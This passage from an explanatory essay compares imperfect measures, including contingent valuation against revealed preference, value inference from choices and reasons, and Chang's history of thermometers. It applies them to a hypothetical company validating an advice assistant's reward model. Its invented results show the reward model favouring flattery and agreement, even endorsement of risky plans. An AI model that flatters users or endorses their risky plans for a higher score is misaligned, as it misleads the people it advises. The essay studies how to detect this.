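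|---|---|
| Never | 96% |
| 20% of the time | 90% |
| 50% of the time | 83% |
| Always | 75% |

Even the small overlap in the second row raises the chance that an objective with three passes is invalid from about 4% to 10%. If the company already has three passes that share all their errors, more passes of the same kind will leave the probability that the objective is valid at 75%, but one pass from an unrelated test will raise it to 90%.

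A failure changes the probability more than a pass does here, because a valid objective rarely fails. With two passes and one failure on independent tests, the probability that the objective is valid drops to 56%, close to its starting value.

The company won't know these rates exactly, but it can estimate them from trial runs with planted faults. These runs can also show whether two tests miss the same faults. If each test misses 6 of 20 faulty reward models and their errors are independent, both should miss about two of the same models. If both miss the same six, the company should treat them as one test, at least for faults of that kind.

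### Pricing things that nobody sells

Economists have spent decades comparing imperfect measures of what people value. A government considering a pollution rule may want to know what a clean beach is worth, but beaches have no market price. In *contingent valuation*, researchers survey people about what they would pay. In *revealed preference* methods, they infer the value from behaviour, such as how much people spend to reach a beach or how much extra they pay for a house with cleaner air. Value learning also draws on both what people say and what they do.

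Each source has a known weakness. Survey respondents don't have to pay, so they may exaggerate. Estimates from travel depend on the analyst's assumptions, including the monetary value of an hour of the traveller's time. A 1995 draft by Carson, Flores and colleagues describes how economists gradually stopped treating estimates from behaviour as the truth. Economists now usually regard a comparison between the two methods as a test of convergent validity.

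*Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies* (Carson, Flores and colleagues, 1996) collected 616 such comparisons from 83 studies. On average, the survey estimate was 0.89 times the estimate from behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.96), and the median ratio was 0.75. If exaggeration were the main error in the surveys, the typical ratio should have been above 1.

The average ratio can mislead, however. When the researchers instead divided the behavioural estimates by the survey estimates, the average was 5.67, mostly because of a few extreme cases. Averages can even contradict each other. If the survey estimate is half the behavioural one for a beach and double it for a forest, the average ratio is 1.25 whichever way you divide, so each method seems to give values 25% higher than the other. The median is safer. It was 0.75 one way and 1.34 the other, which is the same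 result because the two numbers are roughly reciprocals.

Many of the comparisons also came from the same studies. Giving each study equal weight raised the average ratio to 0.92, with an interval that included 1. One team, which had varied its assumptions to show how much an analyst's judgment matters, produced four of the ten highest ratios and seven of the ten lowest.

Some of the remaining differences fit the methods' known errors. Many single-site travel models ignore the value of travellers' time, which makes the site look less valuable than it is. Survey estimates were about 20% below those from single-site models and about 30% below those from multi-site models, which usually make some allowance for time. On average, the survey estimates matched the results of real or simulated sales, although in some of those sales people could benefit without paying, which may have lowered the price.

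The two methods also ranked the estimates similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This agreement is less impressive because the goods ranged from fishing trips to houses outside an earthquake zone, and any sensible method would price the house higher. Without the 106 comparisons that included an estimate above 500, the rank correlation was 0.72 and the ordinary correlation was 0.60.

### Values that leave no behaviour

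In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off the coast of Alaska. Carson and Czajkowski report in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation* that a survey after the spill estimated Americans would pay about $3 billion to prevent a similar one. Most of those people would never visit that coast. Economists call the value they place on it *passive use value*, and it can't be inferred from travel costs or house prices. The 616 comparisons mainly concern things people use, so they give only indirect support to surveys about things people merely want to exist.

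*Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Flores and Meade, 2000) uses the choice between a coal mine and a wildlife sanctuary closed to visitors to describe three views of passive use value. Some economists would give the sanctuary's passive use value no weight. Others accept that it matters but think politicians or experts should judge it, because nobody can put a price on it. A third group, including Carson, Flores and Meade, thinks careful surveys can measure it.

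Large sums depended on the dispute. Exxon sponsored a symposium that produced sharp criticism of the surveys, while Richard Carson had worked on the study for Alaska. NOAA, which was responsible for the damage rules, convened the panel mentioned earlier, led by two Nobel laureates in economics. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point" when courts or officials assess damages, including lost passive use value. Among other safeguards, they recommended a single yes-or-no question framed as a vote. They were judging only one use of the surveys, and an estimate can be a useful starting point in court even if it is inaccurate.

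Votes offer one of the few behavioural checks on passive use value. The 1995 draft by Carson and colleagues mentions a survey in which 70–75% of people said they would support spending on water quality, and 73% of voters then did. In other checks, survey answers predicted behaviour poorly. In Norway, for example, members of an environmental group interviewed people about joining it, and only 10% of those who said they would pay the membership fee did so when asked a month later.

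One possible reason is that people wanted to please the interviewer. Researchers can test for that error even when they don't know the right answer. In an experiment with the *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire, half the respondents answered the interviewer as usual, while the other half wrote their answers down and put them in a locked ballot box. The two groups' amounts did not differ significantly.

A *scope test* checks whether people would pay more for more of a good thing. The earlier test of whether language models valued a large river clean-up at least as highly as a smaller one was a scope test. In a survey that critics often cite, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The test is easier to pass when the same person answers for two sizes, because they can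 see both numbers and try to be consistent. Passing either version shows that the answers move in the right direction, but the amounts could still be wrong.

Contingent valuation is still disputed after thousands of studies. The OECD notes that the economist Jerry Hausman still called it "hopeless" in 2012, partly because of hypothetical answers and insensitivity to scope. Bishop and Boyle more usefully separate the accuracy of a particular study from the potential accuracy of a method. A method may still be useful after one failed bird survey, and its good record for fishing trips doesn't guarantee that its next estimate for a coastline will be accurate. Similarly, even if comparisons between answers work well for questions about mortgages, the advice company can't assume that they work for questions about grief, where a user may do nothing afterwards that shows whether the advice helped.

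### Choices and stated reasons

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used people's choices and their explanations together to try to infer how each person ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness, cooperation and protection of the landscape. The data came from a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies and could explain their choices.

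To estimate the ranking from choices alone, they decided which values each policy served and added up the points. Someone who gave 40 points to one policy that served cooperation and 20 to another would score 60 for cooperation. This method was flawed because all six policies counted as serving cost-effectiveness, so that value received 100 points from everybody and came first, or joint first, whatever people chose.

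To estimate the ranking from reasons alone, they counted how many of a person's explanations mentioned each value. Their combined method used both choices and reasons but gave priority to reasons. If a woman backed a policy and mentioned cooperation but not cost, the method could stop treating her support for it as a sign that she cared about cost. This follows a philosophical view that the reasons people give for a considered choice reflect the values that guided it.

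Two evaluators then read some participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method based on choices did. The method based only on explanations did nearly as well as the combined one.

This is good evidence that the explanations contained information that the points did not, but it is weak evidence that the rankings were right. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 pairs that both judged. They also read the same explanations that the method used, so a participant who gave a good-sounding reason for a selfish choice could have misled both the evaluators and the method. Even the estimate from choices wasn't independent of the reasons, because the researchers had used the participants' explanations to decide which values each policy served.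 And always favoring reasons over choices resolves a conflict between them without finding out what caused it. Liscio and colleagues agree that the best check would be to ask the participants themselves.

They also simulated a system that checks its interpretation of people's explanations, starting with the people whose choices and reasons conflict most. It learned no faster than a system that picked people at random. It tended to pick people who had written few explanations, so their rankings by reasons were mostly ties, and much of the apparent conflict was probably due to missing information.

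### How thermometers improved

Scientists once had a similar problem with temperature and largely solved it, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They replaced touch with a column of liquid, but different liquids gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer is halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water, a thermometer filled with water has risen only a little over a quarter of the way up its scale. Finding out which liquid expands evenly seems to require already knowing the true temperature.

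In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated temperature. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

Victor Regnault avoided that assumption in the 1840s. A bath can't have two temperatures, so he checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed when placed in the same bath. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred air. The test could rule out a type of thermometer but not prove one accurate, since all air thermometers might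 have shared an error. Later theory allowed scientists to correct air thermometers too. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. People start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

The advice company can similarly build a reward model from its raters' choices, use paired edits to find a fault in it, rewrite the question it asks raters, and train a better model. But two of the conditions that helped Regnault may not hold here.

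He could safely assume that each bath had one temperature, but the woman with the restaurant plan may have no settled view of which answer helps her more, so two sound methods could give different results. Denzin goes much further and argues that researchers can never capture objective reality. He thinks each method shows a different side of the subject, and he treats triangulation as an alternative to validation that gives a deeper understanding. His warning is reasonable for a word as broad as "help", but it goes too far for a narrower question such as whether an answer leaves out a serious risk.

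An assistant that millions of people consult may also change what they want from advice. If users grow accustomed to praise, they may find candid answers unhelpful, and a later survey would appear to confirm a reward model that had favoured praise from the start. The company could check for this by surveying people who have never used the assistant as well.

### Reading the advice assistant's results

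Before running its tests, the company lists each test's likely error and whether that error would make the reward model look better or worse than it is. All the results are invented, and most come from earlier tests.

| Test | Likely error | Makes the reward model look | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict raters' held-out choices | Raters like long, agreeable answers | Better | 74% correct |
| Compare assistants after training | Users enjoy flattery | Better | At best 63% prefer the new answers, falling to 52% with more training |
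| Ask users a week later | Their reports are noisy | Worse | The score correlates at 0.45 with reported help and 0.40 with reported agreement |
| Edit one property at a time | Some edits don't make the intended change | Worse | Endorsing a risky plan raises the score by 0.4 |
| Ask an expert panel | Experts are too cautious | Worse | The score favours the panel's choice in 58% of pairs |

The two encouraging results could share an error, a bias toward answers that agree with the user, so the company should count them as little more than one passed test.

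The expected errors explain only some of the unfavorable results. Overcautious experts might account for the panel's result. Noise would weaken both correlations in the survey, but it doesn't explain why the score correlates with agreement almost as strongly as with help. Edits that failed to change the answer should have made the average score move less, not rise. The survey and the edits have different weaknesses, and both suggest that the reward model scores agreement too highly. The company should stop claiming that the scores measure help when a user proposes a risky plan, and should fix the fault before using the scores to train on such questions.

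Other conflicts will be harder to interpret, so the company also agrees on some rules in advance.

1. Check that the methods answered the same question. Lawlor and colleagues describe three ways of estimating how much lower blood pressure protects the heart. Drug trials showed the smallest benefit and genetic studies the largest, the opposite of what the expected biases would produce. But the trials lasted 4.6 years on average, while genes affect blood pressure throughout life. Once the researchers allowed for this, the results were broadly consistent. A user's verdicts tonight and next week may differ for a similar reason.
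2. Don't treat a vague result as a contradiction. If a survey of 30 users finds no clear preference, it hardly counts against a survey of 400 that does.
3. Accept an error as the explanation only if it was on the list beforehand and pushes the result in the observed direction. An explanation that someone thinks of later needs a new test. If the company suspects that users in a good mood rate everything highly, it can ask them how quickly the app loaded, as a negative control. The wording of an answer can't affect loading speed, so a correlation between the two ratings would support the suspicion.
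4. Don't average conflicting results. Pooling makes sense when every method gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, and the company chose these methods because it expected them to be biased in different ways.
5. When a conflict remains, go back to the users involved. Show them both answers and the conflicting verdicts, and ask what each verdict missed.
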